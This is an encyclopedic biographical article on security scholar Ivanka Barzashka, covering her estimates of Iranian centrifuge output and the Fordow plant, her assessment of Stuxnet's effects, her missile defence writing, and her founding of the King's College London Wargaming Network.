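# Ivanka Barzashka: from nuclear security analysis to the King's Wargaming Network

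## Education and the study of Iran's uranium enrichment, to 2011

Ivanka Barzashka is a security scholar and entrepreneur who trained in physics and international relations. She became known for her estimates of how fast Iran could enrich uranium, which she made at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation in Washington. She then moved to King's College London, where she studied cyber sabotage and missile defence and founded the Wargaming Network. A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions for the sides in a conflict and face the consequences. Her later work also deals with strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have no incentive to strike first or escalate to nuclear use. She now runs a defence technology company, according to her author page at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

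Little public information is available about her education. Her biographies at the Bulletin and the European Leadership Network mention physics and international relations, but not where she first studied them or what degrees she took in them. The only degree they name is a later PhD from King's on missile defence strategy.

By September 2009 Barzashka was a researcher in the Strategic Security Program of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). She worked with its vice president, Ivan Oelrich, who called her "my ace research assistant" in the FAS publication *Figuring Out Fordow*. She later managed the organisation's assessment of Iranian nuclear capability. One early product was an online enrichment calculator for people without a technical background, which she conceived and coordinated and which interns and IT staff programmed. It went online just as news broke of a hidden Iranian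 enrichment plant. Much of her published work over the next year and a half was about that plant and the centrifuges meant for it.

### How much work a centrifuge does

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that powers reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for a power reactor and to about 90 percent for a weapon. Iran does this with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate out the slightly lighter uranium-235. One machine enriches uranium very little, so engineers link them into cascades, each with 164 machines at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. The machine at issue in 2009 was the IR-1, Iran's first-generation model. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, Iran developed it from a design supplied by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

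Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, the post that introduced Barzashka's calculator, compares a plant to a pump of fixed power, which can lift a lot of water a little way or a little water a long way. In the same way, one plant can make a lot of reactor fuel or a small amount of bomb material. For P kilograms of product, W kilograms of waste (the "tails") and F kilograms of feed, the work is

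S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the three streams. V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as a mixture gets purer in either direction.

For example, making 1 kg of uranium at 3.5 percent from natural uranium, with 0.4 percent tails, takes 9.97 kg of feed and leaves 8.97 kg of waste. V is 3.08 for the product, 5.47 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so S = 3.08 + 8.97 × 5.47 − 9.97 × 4.87, or about 3.6 SWU. If 4,000 machines made 1,000 kg of this uranium in a year, they would average about 0.9 SWU each. But figures for Iran's output usually give the weight of hexafluoride, which is only about 68 percent uranium. If the 1,000 kg were hexafluoride, the average would drop to about 0.6 SWU.

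Barzashka and Oelrich applied this calculation to Natanz and described their method in Nuclear Engineering International. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civilian use, doesn't collect data on the centrifuges' separative capacity because it accepts that this is a trade secret. But to account for the uranium, its inspectors record how much hexafluoride enters and leaves the cascades, how enriched it is, and how many machines are running. Since the uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, the two analysts could use those records to calculate the enrichment of the tails, which they put at 0.46 percent. They then used the formula to find the total work, and divided it by the number of machines and the operating time to get the output of an average IR-1. The result was 0.44 SWU a year, while published estimates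 at the time ranged from 1.4 to 3.

Most of those higher figures came from unnamed officials or were inferred from the machine's design. For example, the weapons control blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) reproduced a chart by Marvin Miller of MIT that gave 1 to 3 SWU for a Pakistani centrifuge with an aluminium rotor one to two metres long, spinning at 350 metres a second. Iran's atomic energy chief had described a machine 1.8 metres long with the same speed, so the Iranian machine should fall in the same range, provided Iran could build and run it as well as the original.

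In *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010), Joshua Pollack, a consultant to the US government who wrote for the blog Arms Control Wonk, gathered every published estimate he could find. The earliest, from 2003, went as high as 15 SWU, and the estimates fell each time new information came out. Pollack sorted them into "nominal" values (what the design should do) and "actual" ones, and credited Oelrich and Barzashka with leading the 2009 drop. He later added that another analyst, Andreas Persbo, had given an estimate below 1 SWU some months before them.

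Oelrich disliked having his estimate treated as the latest in a series of falling estimates. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Flight Testing a Centrifuge*, he asked readers to imagine estimating the range of a North Korean missile. Before launch, an analyst can quote informed people or work from photographs and the known performance of similar rockets. Once the missile flies, radar measures its performance. Oelrich argued that IAEA inspections were equivalent to the flight test, and that it makes no sense to average a measurement with earlier guesses. His argument was aimed at estimates like the one in Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009), where Pollack had averaged the experts' figures and got 0.97 SWU, give or take 0.86.

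Oelrich was right that these are different kinds of number. But the inspectors measured a whole plant, and deriving a figure for a single machine still requires a judgement about how many machines were actually working. A flight test also measures the missile that flew, whereas the plant that Barzashka and Oelrich wanted to assess hadn't yet started up.

### Fordow

That plant was Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, and four days later Western leaders publicly accused Iran of building it in secret. It was designed to hold 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges, which at 0.44 SWU a year each would provide 1,320 SWU a year.

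In a post that October, Barzashka and Oelrich thought Fordow too small for commercial use but perhaps "sized appropriately" for a modest weapons programme. In an analysis published in the Bulletin on 23 November, they considered it a poor fit for weapons too. Fordow would take close to a century to enrich one year's fuel for a single large power reactor. Making a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium would take more than 3.4 years, and the uranium would have to come either from a conversion plant under inspection or from a secret one that Iran would have to build. Starting from the low-enriched uranium at Natanz would cut the time to about a year, but inspectors would almost certainly notice the theft well before then. If Iran expected to be caught, speed would matter most, and Natanz would be faster because it had more machines.

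Iranian sources had suggested that Fordow had another purpose, as a protected backup that would make bombing Natanz pointless. Barzashka and Oelrich thought it was also too small for that. They pointed out that outsiders might bomb Natanz because of its potential to make weapons, so a backup would deter an attack only if it preserved that potential. Even if Iran's program were purely civilian, Iran would then size its backup plants according to what a bomb required. They also did not accept that an uneconomic plant must be a military one, since a government that has staked its prestige on enrichment may pay far more than the usual price for it.

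They concluded that Fordow made sense only with better machines or as one of several similar sites. Iran had assured the IAEA that it had no other undeclared plants. Oelrich gave this assurance some weight, but Barzashka gave it little because Iran had its own definition of when it had to declare a plant. On 29 November, Iran announced plans for ten more enrichment plants, which seemed to confirm their conclusion. Barzashka argued in *The Revelation of Fordow+10*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, that governments should take the plan seriously. Later evidence has favoured those who doubted it. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) listed known enrichment plants only at Natanz and Fordow as of May 2025.

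### The quarrel over 0.44

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by the physicist David Albright, published a rebuttal within a week. In *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, Albright and Brannan (2009) held that Fordow could make enough material for one bomb in roughly a year, starting from natural uranium, which was close to the US government's estimate. They put output at Natanz at 0.6 to 0.7 SWU per machine, called even that too low, and thought 1.0 to 1.5 reasonable for new cascades at Fordow. They also saw more military value in the site because a plant deep in a mountain might survive the air strikes that followed an Iranian dash for a bomb.

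Much of the gap between one year and 3.4 came from assumptions about how much uranium a bomb needs, rather than about centrifuges. The institute assumed 15 to 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium per bomb, while FAS used 27.8 kg, the IAEA's benchmark for the simplest design. With 0.44 SWU and the institute's other assumptions, Fordow would make about 8.6 kg a year, enough for a 15 kg bomb in 21 months. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) estimated two years, using a machine output close to the FAS figure. In *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, Barzashka defended the larger amount, arguing that a bomb with less uranium needs a more sophisticated design, which takes longer to develop and almost certainly needs a test. That is a fair point about the time to a working weapon, but it doesn't establish how soon Iran could have the material.

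The rest of the dispute was about Natanz. In *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, Albright and Brannan (2009) tested the FAS figure against the plant's known production. With 3,936 machines at 0.44 SWU each and 0.4 percent tails, Natanz would have made 704 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a year, but it was making about 996 kg. They also noted that daily output had held steady from June to October while the number of machines listed as running fell from about 4,920 to 3,936, and argued that many of the listed machines were broken or idle.

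Barzashka and Oelrich (2009) replied at length and rather tartly in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, pointing out that the 996 kg came from Iranian logbooks, which overstated production. Their own figure used independently calibrated measurements, which the IAEA printed in its footnotes. The 0.4 percent was the lowest enrichment found in particles of waste, so it did not indicate the average. Using the lowest machine count in each period to allow for idle machines raised their estimate only from 0.44 to 0.47. The logbooks seemed to show output per machine doubling to 1.0 SWU in the autumn, but the calibrated data showed a rise from 0.43 to 0.49.

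FAS had the stronger case on the 2009 data because it used the better measurements and showed its working. Its forecast was weaker. Barzashka and Oelrich had assumed that Fordow would perform in the near term as Natanz was performing then, and would improve only gradually. But between November 2009 and January 2010, production at Natanz rose from 86 to 117 kg of hexafluoride a month with one cascade fewer, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program*. These were again Iranian estimates, but the rise was large. In February the institute settled on 0.5 to 1.0 SWU, and Pollack declared a truce in Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010). By July, Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2010), in *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?*, put the average at 0.9.

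Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that the machines had not kept improving and had faltered again over the following year. In the later nuclear negotiations, according to the Washington Institute, American officials used a figure of 0.9 to 1.0 SWU and Iranian officials used 0.66. Lincy and Milhollin put the IR-1's average before 2016 at about 0.8. The old figures of 2 and 3 were therefore far too high, as Barzashka and Oelrich had said, and 0.44 was a low point.

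Iran turned Fordow into a research centre under the 2015 nuclear accord, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but resumed enrichment there in 2019 and reached 20 percent in 2021. By 2025 it had added newer IR-6 centrifuges. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that these could produce about 8,000 SWU a year, six times what FAS had expected of the whole plant. The encyclopedia article *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant* reports that the United States dropped twelve heavy bunker-buster bombs on the site in June 2025 and that the head of the IAEA confirmed significant damage.

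### Twenty percent and the fuel swap

During 2010 Barzashka shifted her focus from Iran's capabilities to its intentions. A research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes needed new fuel enriched to about 20 percent. In October 2009 France, Russia and the United States offered to supply it if Iran sent 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad, roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further. The talks failed over the timing of the exchange, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 percent itself.

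Barzashka and Oelrich argued in posts for the Federation of American Scientists that the offer had backfired. They said that refuelling a reactor and limiting enrichment were separate problems, and that by tying them together the three governments had given Tehran a humanitarian reason to enrich further. They warned that a stock of 20 percent uranium would cut the time to a bomb by more than half. The formula supports this warning. Under the assumptions in the calculator post, enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes 1,328 SWU starting from 3.5 percent uranium, and about 400 starting from 20 percent. A bomb would also require some 130 kg of the 20 percent material, and Iran said it had made 17 kg by late June.

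In *Will Iran Give Up Twenty Percent Enrichment?*, Barzashka divided 2010 into three periods to assess whether Iran would stop. She judged that the higher enrichment was at first most likely brinkmanship. She reasoned that a government using the reactor as cover for a bomb would have moved to 20 percent sooner and wouldn't have kept offering to give it up, and that Iran was taking no other steps towards making its own fuel. In May, in the Tehran Declaration brokered by Turkey and Brazil, Iran agreed to send its uranium abroad before receiving the fuel. Barzashka thought that if Washington had accepted, an end to 20 percent enrichment could have become part of a larger deal. Instead, the UN imposed sanctions, and in July Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the enrichment to continue. After that, she considered a halt possible but far less likely.

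This argument depends on inferring Iran's motives from its behaviour, and technical trouble could also explain the slow progress. Barzashka considered the more alarming interpretation unlikely but didn't rule it out. Iran accepted a much lower enrichment ceiling of 3.67 percent in the 2015 accord, so the 20 percent work did prove negotiable, though five years later and on different terms.

When American officials talked that autumn of raising the amount of uranium Iran must ship out to 2,000 kg, Barzashka and Oelrich objected that the new number looked arbitrary and wouldn't reduce the threat as claimed. She still considered a fuel deal necessary for any further engagement.

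Her last major FAS study of the programme, in January 2011, challenged the view that the Natanz plant was performing poorly. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had just said that Iran's enrichment had slowed. Using IAEA data, Barzashka found that the centrifuges had performed about 60 percent better in 2010 than in 2009, according to Eurasia Review's *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010*, which adds that an IAEA official reviewed the study and thought its conclusions solid. She wrote that this could shorten the time to a bomb by as much as 60 percent. That seems too much for the centrifuges alone, since one that works 60 percent faster finishes the same job in about 38 percent less time. Even so, she estimated that Iran would need five months to almost a year to make material for one crude bomb, as GPS Daily's *Iran has boosted atomic bomb ability* reported, and she didn't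 think that was a viable route to a weapon. The computer worm Stuxnet also came to light in 2010, and at King's she later returned to the Natanz data to study the worm's effects.

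## Research at King's on Stuxnet and missile defence, 2011 to 2018

Some time after her January 2011 study of Natanz, Barzashka moved from Washington to the Centre for Science and Security Studies, a research group in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. She was a research associate there by April 2013, when her commentary *Obama's missile defence flexibility* appeared. Her European Leadership Network biography lists her subjects as NATO-Russia cooperation on missile defence and the modelling of "strategic stability in a disarming world". It also includes undated visiting posts at Bulgaria's defence ministry and at a security research centre of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences. In May 2018 she spoke at a conference of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, whose programme (2018) listed her under another part of King's, the Defence Studies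 Department. By February 2019 she was again giving the Centre as her affiliation.

### Did Stuxnet set Iran back?

The Stuxnet worm attacked the control systems at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Most writers attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), the worm changed the centrifuges' speed until they shook apart, while the operators' screens replayed weeks-old readings that looked normal. Managers at the plant blamed the failures on human error.

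When news of Stuxnet broke in 2010, many commentators assumed that it had crippled the Iranian programme. The security firm Kaspersky Lab thought it might have delayed an Iranian weapon by five years or more. The Institute for Science and International Security, Barzashka's opponent in the dispute over Fordow, estimated that it had destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, an article for RUSI's journal, Barzashka (2013) tested these claims against IAEA inspection data, the same kind of data she had earlier used to calculate the output of a centrifuge.

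Barzashka had better evidence on whether Stuxnet slowed Iran's programme than on whether it broke centrifuges. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she relied on the IAEA's physical inventory, which she considered the most credible information available. By that measure, the Natanz plant's performance improved every year, including the period of the supposed attack. She allowed that it might have improved faster without the worm, but thought it "evident that there was no setback during that period". The number of centrifuges at Natanz also grew after August 2010, and Ynetnews' *Study* reported that she told the Telegraph the worm had not hindered Iran's ability to install more.

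The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* gives figures that support the same conclusion. Production of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kg a month during the attack, and the stockpile grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. The number of operating centrifuges fell in the summer and autumn of 2009, although the institute says it rose during the attack. Iran therefore kept production up for part of that time by getting more out of each machine, which fits Barzashka's earlier finding for 2010.

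The estimate of 1,000 destroyed centrifuges came from the same inspectors' reports. The number installed at Natanz peaked at 8,692 in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and by February 2010 the reports showed problems. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* points to one section of the plant where Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of 18 cascades. Those 11 cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, so 1,000 could have been destroyed there.

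But the inspectors weren't recording why Iran had disconnected the centrifuges. IR-1s were unreliable anyway, and the same institute had argued in 2009, before anyone outside had heard of Stuxnet, that many of the machines at Natanz were broken or idle. Barzashka accepted that the worm could have done serious damage, but she called the evidence of this "circumstantial and inconclusive" and left open whether it had got into Natanz at all. The security expert Ralph Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* similarly notes that nobody outside knows how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause.

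The worm could still have destroyed 1,000 machines, as the institute thought, even though production went up. At the outputs that analysts were then debating, 0.44 to 0.9 SWU a year each, 1,000 working IR-1s would make roughly 15 to 31 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a month, while monthly production rose by about 40 kg over the period. Iran also had spares, because more than half of the centrifuges installed in November 2009 were standing unused. Rising output is very hard to reconcile with a loss of five years, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss that kept production from rising faster.

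Barzashka went further and argued that Stuxnet may have been "of net benefit to Iran", if its government wanted a bomb or at least the ability to build one. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* reported one reason, which was that the attack exposed weaknesses at the plant that the Iranians might otherwise have missed. The attack also made them more careful, so a later cyberattack would be harder. Meanwhile, foreign governments believed the programme had suffered a major setback, which let Iran carry on quietly. She also thought the attack had made a diplomatic solution harder.

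These effects are plausible, but none is quantified, and the inspection data can't establish a net benefit because they don't show what would have happened without the worm. Some of the support that newspapers found for her was also weak. The New York Post noted that Iran enriched to 3.5 percent before the attack and to 20 percent after it. This is poor evidence that Stuxnet helped Iran, because Iran took that step as part of the dispute over reactor fuel, months before the worm became public.

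Intelligence agencies disputed her analysis and maintained that Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013). Some public evidence supported them. In *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) noted a "mysterious halt" to enrichment at Natanz in November 2010, asked whether Stuxnet was the cause, and thought production might have fallen. A year-on-year comparison like Barzashka's could easily miss a short stoppage.

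Later estimates mostly fall between the two positions. The Cato Institute cites assessments that the worm damaged about 980 centrifuges and delayed the programme by months. It also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who allowed for a temporary slowdown in enrichment "at best", and Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, who found it unclear whether the worm had any significant effect. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, used Stuxnet to address the wider question of whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Her cost-benefit analysis weighed the value of the operation as well as its cost to both sides, and she concluded that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical equipment instead of information networks. Her conclusion is close to Barzashka's doubt about Stuxnet, but it doesn't depend on how many centrifuges broke.

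Aanonsen's thesis is mainly about how scholars and officials came to see attacks like Stuxnet as strategically useful, and less about whether Stuxnet worked. Aanonsen repeats the estimate of more than 1,000 destroyed centrifuges, citing Albright and his colleagues, without addressing Barzashka's objection to it. Aanonsen argues that academic debate, government warnings and technical reports together made cyber operations look like a natural option between diplomacy and bombing. The thesis quotes a later remark by Lindsay that Stuxnet affected people's understanding of cyber warfare more than Iranian enrichment. If Lindsay is right, Barzashka's article matters mainly as an early check on a belief that spread much faster than the evidence for it.

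Stuxnet's diplomatic effect is still disputed. Some of the writers Aanonsen discusses hold that it helped bring Iran to the negotiating table, the opposite of what Barzashka thought. The Cato Institute points out that Iran offered concessions in 2003, when it was running only 164 centrifuges, and again in the fuel swap of May 2010, before the cyberattack became public. These earlier offers make it hard to credit Stuxnet with Iran's willingness to talk.

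### Missile defence and Russia

Barzashka began writing about missile defence in 2011, with Oelrich and two other analysts, Timur Kadyshev and Götz Neuneck. NATO had agreed the year before to build a joint system with the United States against missiles from outside the region, chiefly Iran's. Russia feared that the interceptors would one day threaten its nuclear missiles. The four called for cooperation and openness to prevent an arms race.

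By spring 2013, progress with Russia on missile defence seemed possible. The United States had just cancelled the last phase of its European plan, which would have put its fastest interceptors in Poland, and President Obama had spoken of having "more flexibility" in his second term. Barzashka doubted that the cancellation would be enough. She wrote that nobody believed the existing system threatened Russia, but that the two governments disagreed about whether future defences could threaten future Russian forces. She thought Moscow had reason to worry because American plans changed with each administration. She listed six steps Washington could take or consider.

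Some of her proposals were meant to reassure Russia. The United States could put its promises in a political declaration, since Republicans in Congress would block a treaty. But a declaration can't be checked, so she proposed inviting Russian officials to the missile defence sites to count launchers. Washington had already invited them to watch flight tests, where they could confirm how fast the interceptors flew. It could also openly acknowledge that defences affect the value of nuclear weapons, and tie new deployments more clearly to Iran's progress, so that deployment would be delayed if the Iranian threat did not grow.

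She also suggested using Russian radars, which could give NATO more time to fire repeatedly at an incoming missile, and she wanted any joint project to have this kind of practical value for both sides. She suggested that NATO could make its plans more predictable by keeping the faster interceptors on land and the slower ones at sea. But she thought cooperation might encourage Russia to build better defences of its own, a risk that supporters of cooperation tended to overlook. Those defences could weaken the American deterrent as arsenals shrank, or the much smaller British and French deterrents. She also warned that a Republican might be president by 2017, which would make a compromise much harder.

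In 2018, the Trump administration was about to publish a review of missile defence. Testimony by the Pentagon's policy chief, John Rood, suggested that some new programmes would be relevant to Russia, with which relations had deteriorated since 2014. These included protection for Washington against cruise missiles, mobile defences for regional conflicts, and research on lasers, space-based sensors and interceptors that could hit several warheads. In *The US May Seek Defenses Against Russian Missiles* (Defense One, 2018), Barzashka wrote that she expected the administration to play down the connection, and argued that if it did mean to defend against Russian missiles, it should say so.

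Barzashka thought a vague strategy would help only briefly. She understood its appeal, since many European allies weren't ready to declare that NATO's defences were aimed at Russia and a NATO summit was two months away. But she expected allies to suspect that the mission was expanding without their consent, and Moscow could say it had been right all along. Under an open strategy, the United States could commit to protecting its forces and allies from limited Russian attacks and promise not to target Russia's strategic nuclear forces. She hoped this openness might eventually lead to an arms control deal covering both offensive and defensive weapons.

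That promise of restraint is the weak point. In 2013 Barzashka had written that declarations without verification would not give Moscow the guarantees it wanted, and that plans change as politics change. Russia had even less reason to trust an American promise in 2018, especially one that came with an announcement that American defences would now target some Russian missiles. Her case for openness with the allies is stronger, because they would have to host the system and help pay for it.

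She also studied Russia's own defences, which she had warned about in 2013. *Russia's Aerospace Defense Strategy and Its Implications for Strategic Stability* (Barzashka, 2019), a conference presentation with some slides from 2017, describes a system meant to counter aircraft, missiles, spacecraft and information systems. According to the presentation, the system strengthens deterrence against nuclear and conventional attack from the air and space, adds to the military power on which Russia's standing rests, and gives Moscow political leverage abroad. This work was a useful change of direction because Western debate had dealt mostly with what American defences would do to Russian missiles.

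Her doctorate at King's was also on missile defence strategy. King's called her "Ms" when it announced the results of her wargames in 2018 and "Dr" in *Powering the Future of Wargaming*, its notice for a lecture in December 2022, so she probably received the degree between those dates.

### The wargames of 2017 and 2018

Two American foundations paid for much of this research. The MacArthur Foundation funded Barzashka's post, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded a project on missile defence and nuclear risk, under a programme on disruptive technologies. King's first described this as a three-year project, but *Wargaming to inform UK and NATO defence and security policy* (King's College London, 2020) refers to five years, so it seems to have run longer than planned. Barzashka led the project and combined qualitative analysis and quantitative modelling with wargames, which were its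 experimental part.

She directed a series of games at King's and at the UK Defence Academy, the defence ministry's college for officers and officials. The two main events, both unclassified, took place at the academy in May 2017 and February 2018. According to King's College London, they were originally meant to examine missile defence and nuclear risk but ended up raising broader questions about deterrence and defence among major powers.

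Teams representing American, NATO and Russian perspectives played against one another in two imagined crises, one starting with domestic turmoil in the Baltic states in 2020 and the other with turmoil in Ukraine in 2023. The players had first-hand policymaking experience or deep knowledge of military strategy and operations. Their backgrounds mattered because the teams had to judge both what a government would accept and what its weapons could do.

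In its announcement, King's said that the players' informed decisions had "produced surprising outcomes" but did not describe them. Barzashka and Wyn Bowen, the head of the School of Security Studies, were to present the final report at King's. The discussants were Philip Sabin, a professor of strategic studies at King's; Vice Admiral Sir Jeremy Blackham, a former deputy chief of the defence staff; and Brad Roberts, who had been responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon. Barzashka took the findings to Oxford in January 2019. The university's *Gaming Integrated Deterrence and Defence in Europe* (2019) advertised "evidence-based propositions on nuclear risk, deterrence and escalation".

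Two events can support little more than "propositions". A game can show that experienced people, given a believable crisis, may choose a course that the designers did not expect. One such case is enough to cast doubt on a theory that nobody would choose it. A game can also show which facts players ask for and which threats they ignore, which is hard to learn from a model in which the analyst has fixed the choices beforehand.

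Two events can't show how likely any outcome is, or what caused it. If a team playing Russia had held back from a limited nuclear strike, the reason might have been NATO's missile defences, but it might equally have been the details of the scenario or one cautious, persuasive player. To isolate the effect of the defences, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with comparable players, including the defences in only some of the runs. They would also need to record their expectations in advance to judge whether an outcome was surprising. The players were also not Russian leaders, however well they knew Russian strategy.

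The designers chose the Ukraine crisis as a setting for the players' decisions and were not trying to predict a war. Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a year before the date in the scenario, therefore does not make the scenario a successful forecast. By the time of the Oxford talk, Barzashka had co-founded the Wargaming Network at King's, where she turned to studying how to make games like these a sounder research method.

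## Founding and directing the King's Wargaming Network, 2018 to 2022

King's launched the Wargaming Network in December 2018 as a research group within its School of Security Studies. According to King's College London's *New Wargaming Network launched at King's* (2018), interest in wargaming had revived as rivalry between major powers returned, and officials, think tanks and academics in Britain and the United States wanted to use games to work out what deterrence now required and how armed forces should adapt. The UK Ministry of Defence had already published its *Wargaming Handbook*, the first publication of its kind in the country's armed forces.

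But small groups of experts in closed military settings still ran most professional wargames, so outsiders could seldom check how a game had led to its conclusions. Universities had done little to change this, and some academics were wary of anything with "gaming" in its name, as King's College London's *Wargaming marches towards the mainstream* (2018) reported. At King's, the subject depended heavily on Philip Sabin, who had taught conflict simulation there since 2003. Barzashka was one of his students. In *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us* (2021), Sabin recalled predicting that wargaming at King's would disappear "with hardly a ripple" when he retired.

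The Network aimed to develop wargaming as a method of inquiry and as a method of learning and teaching. Barzashka and Sabin were its first co-directors. Sabin retired in 2019, and Barzashka became director. In August 2020 David Banks joined King's as Lecturer in Wargaming. He became the Network's academic director, and Barzashka became its managing director, a post she held until 2022. Her work as a director included strategy, fundraising, international partnerships and managing the staff.

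According to her author page at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Barzashka founded the first research organisation at a civilian university dedicated to making wargaming an academic discipline. On its *Wargaming Network* page, King's lists her as one of five founders, with Sabin, James W. E. Smith, Aggie Hirst and Anna Nettleship, and gives the year as 2017. Barzashka began training students and staff to collect data at her own wargames that year, which may explain why King's gives 2017 rather than 2018.

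The claim that it was the first is plausible for a group whose main purpose was to build up the discipline, but King's was not the only civilian university doing research with wargames. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were using them to study nuclear deterrence at about the same time, in the Project on Nuclear Gaming. Most teaching of wargaming took place at American military universities, and King's says that Banks was the first faculty member at any civilian university with "wargaming" in his title.

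The Network opened with a public lecture by Peter Perla, an American expert whose 1990 book gave the field its most widely used definition of a wargame. In April 2019 Air Marshal Edward Stringer, head of the UK Defence Academy, spoke about what Britain had done to revive wargaming and how it should change, according to King's College London's announcement, *Advancing the UK's Analytical Tools to Address Strategic Competition and Modern Deterrence* (2019). Sabin gave the first-anniversary lecture. In 2020 an independent review of research groups at King's described the Network as "one of the more active" in the School, according to a later King's biography of Barzashka.

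### What makes a wargame research

People use wargames for teaching, exploration and analysis, a distinction Lawfare also draws. Barzashka was mainly interested in analytical wargaming, which is meant to answer a research question. In *Five theoretical challenges for analytical wargaming* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), she credited professional wargamers with good progress on technique but thought the theory needed more work. Her five challenges all concerned "what we can know and how we can know" through wargaming, and she began with the purpose of a game. A training game with a far-fetched scenario can still succeed if the players learn something, but an analytical game has to produce evidence that people who didn't take part can assess.

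That evidence consists mostly of human judgements, such as what the players decide and what they expect to happen next. In a 2020 essay on NATO, Barzashka and the Dutch diplomat Timo Koster grouped wargaming with other ways of collecting judgements about the future, including risk analysis and intelligence analysts' structured techniques. They argued that past cases alone can't reliably test a theory about future conflict, and that a theory with predictive power should also be tested against collective judgement. They cited *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in support.

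The comparison with forecasting is limited. Tetlock could score his forecasters and learn whose judgement to trust because the answers to his questions later became known, but a wargame about a nuclear crisis that never happens has no outcome to score. If experienced players agree, they may be right, or they may have had the same training. Still, deterrence works through what officials believe, and for some questions the beliefs of former officials are what a researcher needs to study.

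The umpire's judgement also affects the results. Barzashka's games at King's relied on the judgement of players and umpires rather than fixed rules to settle what happened. Sabin warned that umpires in such games tend to pick the most likely outcome at every step, which makes the whole course of events too "average". If a game has ten independent steps and the umpire always chooses an outcome with an 80 percent chance, the chance of that whole sequence is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Choosing the worst plausible outcome each time instead makes the results unrepresentative in a different way. At a minimum, a researcher would need to record the reason for each ruling and check whether another umpire's rulings changed the result.

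Games with fixed rules avoid some of this. The Project on Nuclear Gaming built one called Signal, where players compete economically and militarily in an imaginary world. Because Signal also runs on computers, researchers can repeat it far more easily than a two-day meeting of former officials. Sabin doubted that such an abstract game could capture modern crises, and suggested that playing it might feel more like Risk than like the dread of nuclear escalation. He preferred the realism of the King's games, but he was not neutral, since he had co-founded the Network. Neither approach combined realistic decisions with enough repetitions to show what caused those decisions.

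Barzashka developed two methods, which she presented at King's in a November lecture, probably in 2019. According to King's College London's *King's Scholarship*, one was for studying escalation and nuclear risk in Europe, and the other was for developing a NATO "theory of success" in grey-zone conflicts (hostile campaigns short of open war) that carried a nuclear risk. A theory of success is an explicit account of how a course of action is supposed to achieve its goal. The idea became central to her policy proposals the following year.

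### Evidence to Parliament

In 2020 the Commons Defence Committee held an inquiry into how the British government should conduct the Integrated Review, a reassessment of its foreign, defence, security and development policy. Barzashka submitted written evidence that, King's College London reported, called for the government to make "fundamental changes to the way it analyses strategic problems". She argued that these were needed because Britain faced several opponents with long-term strategies who would adapt to its actions, and competing with them would take a sustained effort across the whole government.

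The Ministry of Defence had recently set up two bodies that could help: a Defence Wargaming Centre in its science laboratory, Dstl, and a unit for strategic net assessment, the systematic comparison of a country's long-term strengths and weaknesses with those of its rivals. Barzashka saw them as a sign that ministers recognised the need for better analysis. But according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *In Search of Strategy* (2020), she was unsure how far the review would involve them and thought it could benefit from new methods the government wasn't using.

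The committee closely followed her point in recommending that the government explain what role the two bodies would play. It also asked how the government would challenge the assumptions behind its defence strategy. That request owed at least as much to another witness, Harlan Ullman, who had argued that no strategy can overcome mistaken assumptions and that officials should build formal challenge into the process. The committee's recommendations did not include her broader call for new methods.

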